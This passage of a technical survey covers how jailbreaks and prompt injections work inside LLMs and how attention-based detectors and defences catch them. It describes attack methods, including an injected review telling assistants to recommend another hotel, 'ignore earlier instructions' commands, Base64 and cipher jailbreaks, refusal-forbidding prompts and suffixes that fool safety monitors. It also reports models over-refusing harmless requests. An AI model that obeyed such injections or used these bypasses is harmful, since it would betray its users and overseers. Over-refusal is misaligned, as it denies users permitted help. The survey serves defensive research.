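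The request's tokens contributed about equally to the suppressed and persistent heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The attack text's median contribution, by contrast, was about −1.5 in suppressed heads and +1.5 in persistent ones, and about −4 and +2 in Llama-3-70B. The suppression therefore comes from the attack text, but the formula does not show how the text causes it.

Because $z_k$ multiplies the attention a head gives to text by a measure of the text's content, the same value can have different causes. Attack text that draws 30% of a head's attention and lies five standard deviations below the harmless average contributes −1.5, mainly because of its content. Text that draws 75% and lies only two below contributes the same amount, mainly because it captures more attention.

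The negative score could come from hostile content in the attack text or from attention to a token that writes nothing. Attack text that merely crowded out the request, and whose values matched the harmless average, would contribute zero however much attention it took. But an attention sink with an empty value vector can score below zero. If a head's average on harmless prompts is 3 and its standard deviation is 1, the sink lies three standard deviations below the average, and half of the head's attention on it gives −1.5.

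Reporting the two factors separately would resolve much of this, as would reporting the request's contribution when it stands alone. Without that baseline, the near-zero figure under attack could reflect lost attention or be normal for these heads. The subtraction experiment cannot help because it changes the heads' output but not their attention weights.

### Reading the remaining signal to detect attacks

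If a model's activations still indicate harm while it complies, a monitor could detect that signal before the answer begins. Yin and colleagues built such a detector. It projects each component's output at the end of the instruction onto the refusal direction and standardises the result against harmless prompts to give a score. It then averages the $m$ highest scores among components whose overlap between harmful and harmless prompts is below 0.3, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The detector requires no model training and only one pass over the prompt, although the researchers used labelled examples to choose the components, $m$ and the threshold.

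The detector does not depend specifically on the persistent heads. For Llama-3-8B, 1,055 components qualified, more than the model has heads, and the detector averaged the top 875. An attack that suppresses 21 heads therefore has little effect on the average. Averaging so many components may explain the detector's performance better than the special role of any group of heads.

The team tested the detector on ten sets of harmful and harmless prompts, three of which consisted of attacks. The scores are macro-F1, weighted by the size of each set. Macro-F1 averages accuracy-like scores for the harmful and harmless classes, and a perfect detector scores 1.

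| Model read by the detector | Model's own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 |

The detector does much better than the models' own refusals, particularly for models that refuse poorly. WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful prompts, scored 0.880 overall, slightly below the detector on Llama-3-8B, but it did better than that version of the detector on all three attack sets. On the attacks built from HarmBench, for instance, WildGuard scored 0.922 and the detector 0.891.

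The detector's main practical weakness is false alarms. On a set of harmless prompts written to look alarming, the Llama-3-8B detector correctly passed only 41.8%. The model's own refusal behaviour did worse, passing 32.9%, but a service that blocked every prompt the detector flagged would still reject more than half of these harmless prompts. The detector also needs white-box access to the model.

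These tests used attacks from existing benchmarks, none of them developed against the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for text that both prevents refusal and lowers the average score. Spreading the signal over hundreds of components may make that search harder, and training methods such as head-level dropout are meant to spread refusal itself across many components too.

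## Injected instructions and the shift of attention away from the user's task

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the reviews on a hotel's web page. One review contains a prompt injection, an instruction for AI assistants to recommend a different hotel. The model receives the request and the page as one sequence of tokens, and a standard transformer has no separate channel for text that it should read but not obey. The injection succeeds if the assistant recommends the other hotel.

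Recent models resist most attacks of this kind in their developers' own tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures of 97.13% robustness to instructions hidden in outside content, meaning about one attack in 35 succeeds, and 99.99% robustness to direct attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

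Finished products can be far more exposed. A June review of 100 agents in commercial use found that only 11% resisted an attack from a single hostile document, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026). The figures are not directly comparable, because an agent's exposure also depends on its tools and permissions. High scores on common tests may also mean little by now, since OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated them. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security firm PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

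### The distraction effect

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, November 2024) describes a trace that prompt injections leave in the attention weights. The researchers summed each head's attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, to the trusted instruction. Some heads gave that instruction a large share of their attention when the data was ordinary, but moved much of it to the injected instruction when the data contained one. The researchers call this the distraction effect. The heads that show it most clearly are mainly in the first few or middle layers of the five models they studied.

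A model must get information from an injected instruction to follow it, so some attention has to go there. The finding that the same few heads responded to different attacks and datasets is more useful, because it suggested that a detector could monitor those heads alone.

Hung and colleagues also compared several ways of presenting the injected instruction. The simplest added only the instruction to the data, and the most elaborate added special characters, a command to ignore earlier instructions and a fake answer to the user's task. The more successful methods left less attention on the user's instruction. The elaborate versions are also longer, which by itself dilutes that attention. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since longer data lowered the attention only slightly in a separate test on Llama-3-8B. But the team did not restore the lost attention to see whether the model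 returned to the user's task, so these experiments do not show that the shift causes the model to obey the injected instruction.

### How Attention Tracker works

Attention Tracker is the detector that Hung and colleagues built on this effect. To choose its heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences to serve as data, and they paired these with an instruction to say a certain word. For the attack versions, they added a plain command to ignore the instruction and say something else. They then measured each head's attention to the original instruction and kept the head if

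$$\mu_N - k\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\sigma_A$$

Here $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation on normal inputs, $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are those on attacks, and $k$ is 4. The rule keeps only heads with a wide gap between the two distributions. In Llama-3-8B it kept three heads, about 0.3% of the total. On deepset, a public set of short prompts, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.821 for all heads and 0.869 for the single head that remained at $k = 5$.

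For a new input, the detector averages the selected heads' attention to the instruction, which gives the focus score. The published formula uses the raw attention weights. The released code instead uses a ratio, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out:

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \frac{A^h(I)}{A^h(I) + A^h(D)}$$

$H$ is the set of selected heads, and $A^h(I)$ and $A^h(D)$ are head $h$'s total attention to the instruction and the data. The ratio leaves out attention sinks and template tokens. A head with 90% of its attention on the first token, 8% on the instruction and 2% on the data therefore scores 0.8.

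An invented example shows the whole procedure. Two heads produce these focus scores on the synthetic sentences:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs: mean and standard deviation | 0.80 and 0.03 | 0.70 and 0.06 |
| Attacks: mean and standard deviation | 0.35 and 0.04 | 0.40 and 0.05 |
| Normal mean minus 4 standard deviations | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Attack mean plus 4 standard deviations | 0.51 | 0.60 |
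| Selected | Yes | No |

Head B's focus drops a lot under attack, but the rule excludes it because its scores vary too much. Suppose head A and two others qualify, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.6. On the hotel page without the planted sentence, the three heads score 0.78, 0.72 and 0.84, for an average of 0.78, so the page passes. With the sentence, they score 0.41, 0.30 and 0.52, for an average of 0.41, so the detector flags the page. An injection that lowered the average only to 0.65 would go undetected.

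The method, which Hung and colleagues describe as training-free, updates no model weights, but an operator still needs labelled examples to choose the heads and set a sensible threshold. The detector requires no extra run of the model because it uses the attention weights from the run that produces the answer.

The method's original results are now of historical interest. On five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset. The tests did not include agents that read tool output.

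### Tests on agents

Kawasaki and Lee ran Attention Tracker on the same five models in October 2026, this time with agent tasks. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. They also corrected an error in the original code that, for most of the models, inserted a second start-of-text token and shifted every later position by one. The corrected detector still averaged 0.97 on deepset, so the error does not explain the high original scores.

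The other three test sets were AgentDojo, with multi-step tasks in banking and workplace chat; InjecAgent, with attacks in the output of 16 kinds of tool; and LLMail-Inject, with attack emails from a competition. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models. AttnDA, Kawasaki and Lee's classifier, uses the same focus scores.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | AttnDA, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, trained on the same set | AttnDA, trained on the same set |
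|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On AgentDojo, the attention heads selected using synthetic sentences detected injections little better than chance. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of harmless and injected inputs largely overlapped, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

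One possible reason is that the focus score is a ratio, so longer data lowers it even without an injection. Suppose that the instruction contributes 40 units to a head's softmax denominator, a short web page contributes 10 and an injected sentence contributes 30. The head's focus score is 40/50, or 0.80, without the injection and 40/80, or 0.50, with it. If the page is ten times as long and contributes 100 units, the scores become 40/140, or 0.29, and 40/170, or 0.24. A threshold of 0.6 would then flag the harmless page too, and the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05.

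Besides length, the type of task may be a problem. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, the model has to attend closely to the file, so low focus on the user's words is normal.

AttnDA drops the rule for choosing heads and gives every head a weight:

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_A^h - \mu_N^h}{(1-\varepsilon)(v_N^h + v_A^h) + \varepsilon}$$

The numerator is the change in the head's mean focus score under attack, $v_N^h$ and $v_A^h$ are the variances on normal inputs and attacks, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the weights stable. The detector multiplies each head's focus score by its weight, sums the results and flags the input if the total is high. Heads with large, consistent changes count most. A head whose focus on the instruction rises under attack gets a positive weight, whereas Attention Tracker discards it.

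On AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B gave the user's task a larger share of attention under attack, and these heads held 27.1% of the classifier's squared weight. On the other datasets, such heads held at most 3.6%. The distraction effect is therefore not uniform, at least in this small model. About a quarter of the heads did not keep a consistent sign when the researchers resampled the training data, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

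The important heads also differed between datasets. Kawasaki and Lee found cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.17 between the AttnDA weights from AgentDojo and those from each of the other datasets, compared with 0.80 between two random resamples of AgentDojo. Consistent with this, AttnDA classifiers trained on other data scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. To protect an agent, an operator evidently needs training examples from that kind of agent.

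More complex classifiers overfitted. When a classifier trained on AgentDojo with Qwen2-1.5B also modelled correlations between heads in the same layer, its score rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on AgentDojo but fell from 0.86 to 0.31 on LLMail-Inject. Attention still transferred better than the model's internal vectors. Over all 12 pairings of different training and test sets, AttnDA averaged 0.79, Attention Tracker 0.75 and a classifier on the last layer's vectors 0.58. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that attention weights contain less information about the particular words in a text, so a classifier has fewer irrelevant details to learn.

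The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples, split between training and testing. For AttnDA trained on AgentDojo, the 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 is well above Attention Tracker's 0.62 but too wide to establish how reliable the classifier would be in use.

### Successful and failed injections

A detector can look for an injected instruction or for signs that the model is about to follow one. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested for these separately on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They ran 2,000 attacks on each, and another model judged that the answer materially followed the injected instruction in 800 cases for Qwen and 569 for Gemma. They then measured how well five internal signals distinguished the successful attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts, and the failed attacks from the same prompts.

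Attention Tracker was one of the five. PIShield trains a linear classifier on the last prompt token's residual stream vector to recognise injected prompts. An exposure probe uses a similar vector but is trained on agent runs to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. J-Lens translates internal vectors into words the model is disposed to produce and checks for words such as "injection" and "fake". The role signal measures how closely the model's representation of the outside text resembles that of a system message.

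| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role signal | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks on both models and among the weaker ones at detecting failed attacks. PIShield showed the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey explain that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore reject, while attention to the outside text reflects its influence on the answer. An operator might reasonably use both kinds of signal, because a failed attack does no immediate harm but shows that someone is trying to inject instructions, and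 their next version may succeed.

Across all attacks, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, far below its 2024 scores. Its heads, 19 in Qwen and 12 in Gemma, were selected using the same kind of synthetic sentences as before. They worked much better on successful attacks here than heads selected this way had on AgentDojo, perhaps because every prompt followed one fixed template with a clearly marked task and a single block of outside content.

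The comparison between successful and failed attacks has a confound, especially for Gemma. To obtain more successes, the researchers took some failed attacks, added a directive presenting the embedded instruction as authoritative, and kept the versions that worked. These make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks but only 53 of Qwen's 800. The added directive could draw attention to the outside text whether or not the model obeys the embedded instruction. The Qwen result is harder to explain this way, although its successful and failed attacks may also differ in length and wording. Comparing successful and failed versions of the same attack that differ only slightly would give a cleaner test.

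Training a detector to predict whether an attack will succeed may work better still. Gupta and Tembey cite BASIS, a parallel study by Qin and colleagues, in which a detector of injected text scored 1.000 at finding that text but only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A detector trained directly on successful and failed attacks scored 0.953 at predicting success.

### Locating and removing injected text

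Rejecting a whole web page because of one planted sentence prevents the assistant from doing its job, and an attacker may want exactly that. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, therefore built Rennervate, which uses attention to find the injected tokens and delete them. (The defence Heads of Security instead uses learned gates to limit attention to untrusted text.)

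Rennervate lets the model begin its answer and records how much attention each of the first 32 answer tokens gives to each input token in every head. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so each input token gets 32,768 attention values. A small network with 0.5 to 0.8 million parameters learns which answer tokens and heads are most informative, then estimates whether the input token belongs to an injected instruction.

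The estimates are noisy, so Rennervate averages each one over a five-token window. It reports an attack if more than five consecutive tokens look injected. It can then delete the suspicious tokens and give the cleaned text to the model. An agent's software would have to hold back the first answer until this check finished, because those 32 tokens might already contain a harmful command.

Reading several answer tokens makes detection much more accurate. In Dolly, one of the five models in the study, accuracy was 80.9% with one answer token, 93.0% with two and 98.2% with 16. Attention Tracker reads only the position that produces the first answer token, so it misses any signal that appears only later.

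Zhong and colleagues trained Rennervate's detector on 100,000 examples and tested it on 10,000 others from the same collection. Its accuracy was between 97.9% and 99.6%, depending on the model. Attention Tracker reached 83.2% on Llama-3-8B, where it wrongly flagged 14.0% of harmless inputs and missed 19.5% of attacks. The comparison favours Rennervate because it was trained on the same kinds of attack. Deleting the flagged tokens reduced the attack success rate from 61–86% to at most 0.2%. Most of the injected instructions in this collection were simple questions unrelated to the user's task, such as asking for the first month of the year, and may be easier to locate than instructions that fit their surroundings.

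Performance was less consistent on new tasks. When the user asked whether two sentences meant the same thing and the attacker injected a request to judge another text's sentiment, the Llama-3-8B version missed 35.3% of injections. After cleaning, 23.9% of these attacks still succeeded, down from 88.2%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded against Llama-3-8B up to 19% of the time.

Deletion can damage the user's data. On the original collection, a judge preferred answers based on cleaned text to answers based on uncontaminated text 44% to 47% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. In a grammar-correction task, the figure fell to between 2% and 17%. Rennervate often removed the injected command but left some of the text the command referred to, which then ended up in the answer. Grammar correction also requires nearly exact wording, so deleting a single legitimate word can spoil the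 result.

### Access to attention weights

These detectors need attention weights that most deployed systems never store. Fast attention software computes a head's output piece by piece and does not return the full table of weights. Gupta and Tembey had to switch to a slower implementation for Attention Tracker, while the other four signals worked with the fast one.

The slower implementation uses a lot of memory because a head's table for $T$ tokens has $T^2$ entries. Kawasaki and Lee found that peak memory rose from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens, while a classifier on internal vectors needed only 2.2 GB. If the extra 7.9 GB grows with the square of the length, an input of 16,384 tokens would need about 500 GB more. Limited memory also restricted Kawasaki and Lee to two of AgentDojo's task areas, which is why their sample was small.

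Most of this overhead is avoidable in principle. Attention Tracker uses only the attention weights at the last position, so software could compute that one row of the attention matrix for each selected head and leave the rest to the fast method. Kawasaki and Lee propose something similar but have not built it. Rennervate would need 32 rows, one for each answer token.

Customers of a closed model cannot see its attention, but the provider could run a detector for them or publish the focus scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that customers could instead run a small open model with Rennervate on a single graphics card and send only the cleaned text to the closed model. However, this method relies on the small model's attention, so it might miss an injection that has no effect on the small model but works on the larger one.

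Hybrid models pose a different problem, because only some of their layers use full attention. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ten of the 40 layers do (layers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39). The others also pass information between positions, but they do not produce a table of attention weights that a detector could read. Attention Tracker still detected successful attacks better in this model than in Gemma, where it could read all 30 layers. Ten layers can evidently provide a useful signal, but an injected instruction whose influence travelled mainly through the unreadable layers could leave the focus score almost unchanged.

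## Explanations of attack success that do not rest on attention

A shift in attention during a successful attack may cause the success, be one step in a longer causal chain, or be a side effect. Other explanations attribute the success to the MLP layers that process the attacker's tokens, gaps in safety training, a conflict between refusing and helping, or changes spread across the whole refusal computation. Distinguishing these from redirected attention requires experiments where the competing explanations predict different outcomes.

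### Signals that form in the MLP layers

Each neuron in an MLP layer compares the residual stream vector $x$ at one position with a learned pattern $w_k$ and, if they match, adds a multiple of a fixed vector $u_k$. In simplified form,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_k f(w_k \cdot x)\, u_k$$

where $f$ is close to zero for a poor match and grows with a better one. The output affects the keys and values that later attention heads compute for that token. A suffix token might therefore draw attention only because an early MLP changed its key, in which case attention merely transports a signal that the MLP made.

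A 2026 workshop paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, traced how GCG suffixes fool four safety classifiers from the BERT family, small models that label a text instead of continuing it. Patching experiments showed that the adversarial signal forms in early MLP layers at the suffix, then reaches other positions through the suffix tokens' attention keys. Separate suffix searches converged on the same small set of neurons. By interpreting these neurons, the researchers could write readable adversarial texts, which also fooled NemoGuard safety monitors at least ten times as large.

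Keys determine how much attention a token receives, so the second stage of this chain redirects attention. In the study's account, the attack starts in the MLPs but still requires attention.

The chain may work differently in chat models. In a BERT model, every token can attend to every other, so the suffix can change how the model represents the request. In a chat model, the request's tokens come before the suffix and cannot attend to it, so a payload in the suffix would have to act on the template tokens or the answer. The attack's success against NemoGuard shows that larger monitors respond to some of the same features, but it does not show that the signal forms and moves through the model in the same way.

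*From Stories to Features* (2026) compared chat models' internal vectors at the last template token with and without a GCG suffix. The suffixes consistently shifted these vectors towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling ciphered requests, so the model may process a meaningless suffix somewhat like a cipher. Both attention and MLPs have acted by the last template token, so this measurement cannot show where the shifts originated.

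A researcher could test the payload's effect separately from that of redirected attention. They would hold a chat model's attention weights at their values during the attack and replace the early MLP outputs at the suffix with those from a random suffix. If the model then refused, this would show that the attack needs the payload's content as well as the shift in attention. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

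### Harm that the model does not recognise

A model can attend closely to a request without recognising it as harmful. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed mismatched generalisation as one reason. A model learns many languages, formats and codes during pretraining, but safety training covers fewer of them. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse requests in that format.

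Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. They used 32 harmful requests, with both the request and the answer in Base64. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and Claude v1.3 with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its results were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. Wei and colleagues conclude that greater capability can create new vulnerabilities, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

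Failed recognition explains only part of these results. When the request was in Base64 but the answer was not, GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests and Claude with none, so both models evidently still refused most of the requests they had to decode. Encoding the answer must also have contributed to the attack's success, perhaps by making the model's own partly written answer look less harmful.

Ciphers are still prominent in attacks on deployed systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from bug bounties, professional testers and published research, and 19 of them use ciphers.

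Unusual formats can also make models refuse too much. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent matching harmful and harmless requests to four open models in three forms: plain text, the same text inside a template that announced an encoding, and that template with the letters of the request replaced by look-alike characters. The table shows refusal rates for harmful requests, then for harmless ones.

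| Model | Plain text | Template only | Template and look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. The template caused most of this change in Llama, while the characters caused it in Qwen. Testing only harmful requests would have missed the problem and made all four models look safe. Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the result using the models' internal vectors but withdrew that analysis. Attention could still be involved, since an unfamiliar template might draw it away from the request.

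Other work suggests that a model that can decode a cipher also represents the harm in the decoded text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested harm detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers. Without retraining, the detectors reached an AUROC of 0.9885. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that detectors trained only on plain text were inadequate but improved dramatically when their training included a single family of ciphers. The model may therefore represent the harm in a somewhat different form, which a detector can be trained to detect but which does not trigger the model's own refusal mechanism.

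In a cipher attack, the ciphertext is the request itself, so it does not have to draw attention away from the request. A researcher could test whether attention still matters by increasing the template tokens' attention to the ciphertext. If the model has not detected the harm, more attention should not make it refuse. No one appears to have run this experiment either.

### Recognised harm that another objective outweighs

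Wei and colleagues' other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two objectives against the third. In one test, when the prompt ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 complied with 8 of 32 harmful requests. It complied with none when the researchers reversed the prompt's rules. In another test, asking the model to begin its response agreeably worked 7 times, while asking for a neutral greeting worked twice, a difference that could be due to chance.

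Wei and colleagues do not expect larger models to solve this problem, because the conflict is part of the training objective. The method they discuss teaches a model to refuse but also penalises it for moving too far from its base model.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for this conflict in individual attention heads. Their attack places text that invites a continuation after the user's turn instead of inside it. They identified the ten heads in Llama-2-7B with the most influence on the outcome and zeroed each one. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if zeroing it made the attack succeed less often.

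Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five cut attack success on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The model wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, so some answers counted as successes might have turned into refusals if they had continued.

Scaling a head's output does not change that head's own attention weights. The relative strength of the heads' outputs can therefore determine whether a model refuses, even if those heads attend to the same positions as before. This experiment cannot show whether the attack itself works by redirecting their attention.

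The safety heads had different functions in the two models that Deng and colleagues studied. When they asked Llama-2 to judge whether requests were harmful, zeroing its safety heads reduced correct detection from 89.0% to 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's detection stayed at 97.1% when its safety heads were zeroed, so they seem to help produce the refusal rather than recognise the harm.

If competing objectives explain an attack, the model should still represent the request as harmful while it complies. Yin and colleagues' persistent heads are consistent with this, although those heads may be responding to the attack text rather than to the harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal judgement of harm. *HARC* reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in late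 layers, where a model could represent harm without a strong tendency to refuse.

The clearest evidence comes from role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and placed both in four role-play prompts. They measured the average difference between the internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests, written $r$ for plain prompts and $\delta$ for role-play prompts. The share of the original difference that survives is approximately

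$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction. During successful attacks, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the template tokens. At the template tokens, it was weaker when the model complied than when it still refused. Reversing selected internal changes at these tokens restored refusal.

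These results rule out a simple failure to recognise harm, but not redirected attention. Attention has to carry the signal from the request to the template tokens, so the signal could weaken because heads attend to the role-play text instead. It could also weaken because the content of that text opposes refusal, or because MLPs no longer turn the signal into a refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced attention and MLP outputs separately in Llama-3.1-8B, which can distinguish the MLP explanation from the other two. But replacing a head's output changes both where it attends and what it writes, so it cannot separate redirected attention from opposing content.

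A role-play attack might succeed because the request loses attention or because of the role-play's content. To test this, a researcher could leave the role-play text in place, raise the request's share of attention to the level it has without the role-play, and shrink the other attention weights in proportion. If the model then refused, lost attention would be important to the attack. If it still complied, the role-play's content would be a better explanation. No one seems to have run this test.

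### Changes throughout the refusal computation

Most of the studies so far examine one kind of attack. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven jailbreaks on five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers trained detectors to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by their internal vectors, then searched for the heads and MLP layers that push the model towards refusing or agreeing. They scored each component $c$ by how much its output $o_c$ directly favours a refusal word over an agreeable one:

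$$s_c = o_c \cdot (u_{\text{Sorry}} - u_{\text{Sure}})$$

Here $u$ is the vector that the model uses to compute a word's output score. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest refusal head was head 14 in layer 21, and the strongest agreement head was head 4 in layer 26. Among the MLPs, the one in layer 22 contributed most to agreement. Vicuna-7B has the same base model but different later training. Its two main heads were in the same places, so pretraining may already have given these heads much of their role.

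The next table shows how strongly the two heads responded to each jailbreak in Llama-2-7B. A score of 1 equals the head's average response, measured on harmless prompts for the agreement head and on plain harmful prompts for the refusal head.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
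| PAIR (request rewritten by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted request inside code) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz (automatically varied templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN (automatically written framing) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The table shows a less uniform pattern than He and colleagues' conclusion that every jailbreak suppresses refusal components and strengthens agreement components. GCG and PAIR greatly strengthened the agreement head without weakening the refusal head. GPTFuzz weakened the refusal head and hardly affected the agreement head. The MLP in layer 22 moved away from refusal under most attacks, but towards it under AutoDAN and GPTFuzz. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) also found differences between attacks in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*.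 He and colleagues describe such differences as a distinct pattern for each method.

Across the five models, the main refusal head's score stayed at or above 0.73 under GCG. This is hard to explain if a suffix works simply by drawing refusal heads' attention away from the request. The result is compatible with the attention shift that Arditi and colleagues found in eight heads of a Qwen model, because the scoring method could miss earlier heads that affect refusal only indirectly. But it suggests that some suffixes succeed largely by promoting agreement.

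The researchers also found that prompts were scored as more harmless by the detectors when jailbreaks changed the two heads more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. These correlations do not establish that the heads cause the change. Some correlation is expected because the heads' outputs become part of the vectors that later layers process.

JailbreakScope measures the heads' outputs but not their attention patterns. The refusal head's low score under DeepInception could therefore mean that the head attends less to the request, or that the positions it attends to hold different content. Copying only the attention weights from a refusing run into the altered heads, where the tokens can be matched, would distinguish these causes. JailbreakScope does not report such an experiment.

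### What each explanation predicts

Restoring the request's lost share of attention, while leaving the attack text in place, would separate most of these explanations.

| Explanation | Harm signal at the request | Prediction if the request regains its attention | Closest experiment so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected attention | Intact | Refusal returns | Knockout of suffixes in small chat models |
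| MLP payload | Intact in a chat model | Refusal returns only if the payload works mainly by drawing attention | Patching in four classifiers |
| Unrecognised harm | Weak or in an unfamiliar form | Compliance continues | Comparison of encoded harmful and harmless requests |
| Competing objectives | Intact | Compliance continues | Scaling of head outputs in two chat models |
| Changes throughout the computation | Varies by attack | Refusal returns partly, or only for some attacks | Measurement of head outputs in five chat models |

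The attention account works best for adversarial suffixes. The knockout by Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped most of these attacks even when the model had to begin its answer agreeably, so competing objectives alone do not explain them. But *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* indicates that the suffix's content also matters.

The attention explanation also fits prompt injections reasonably well, since Attention Tracker detected successful ones well. But that evidence is correlational, and a model may attend to an injected instruction because it is already treating the instruction as a command.

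Redirected attention is a plausible but unproven explanation for the success of role-play attacks. Diluting a harmful request with harmless padding rarely defeats recent models on its own. Fragmented requests may succeed because the model does not detect the harm in the combined pieces.

Attention routing is least able to explain why ciphers and prompts that forbid refusal succeed. A model has to read a ciphered request to answer it, and rules against refusing can work through ordinary instruction following. Against these attacks, a defence that only returned attention to the request might still leave the model willing to answer, because the model already understands the request.

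## Changing attention weights at run time

Some jailbreak defences change a trained model's attention weights while it processes a prompt. Hijacking Suppression weakens the strongest influences on the template tokens, Attention Sharpening increases the existing differences between a head's attention weights, and DETAM moves attention back to the user's underlying request. None of them requires training, unlike the learned head scaling that Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AttentionSwitch*.

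### Hijacking Suppression

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed Hijacking Suppression after finding that successful GCG suffixes dominate the template tokens. The defence treats what one head carries from one token of the user's text to one template token as a single contribution. It ranks all contributions by attention weight and multiplies the top 1% by 0.1.

In a model with 1,024 heads and five template tokens, a 40-token prompt makes 204,800 contributions, and the defence weakens 1% of them, or 2,048. If the suffix makes up half of the prompt, knocking out the path from the suffix to the template tokens would remove 102,400.

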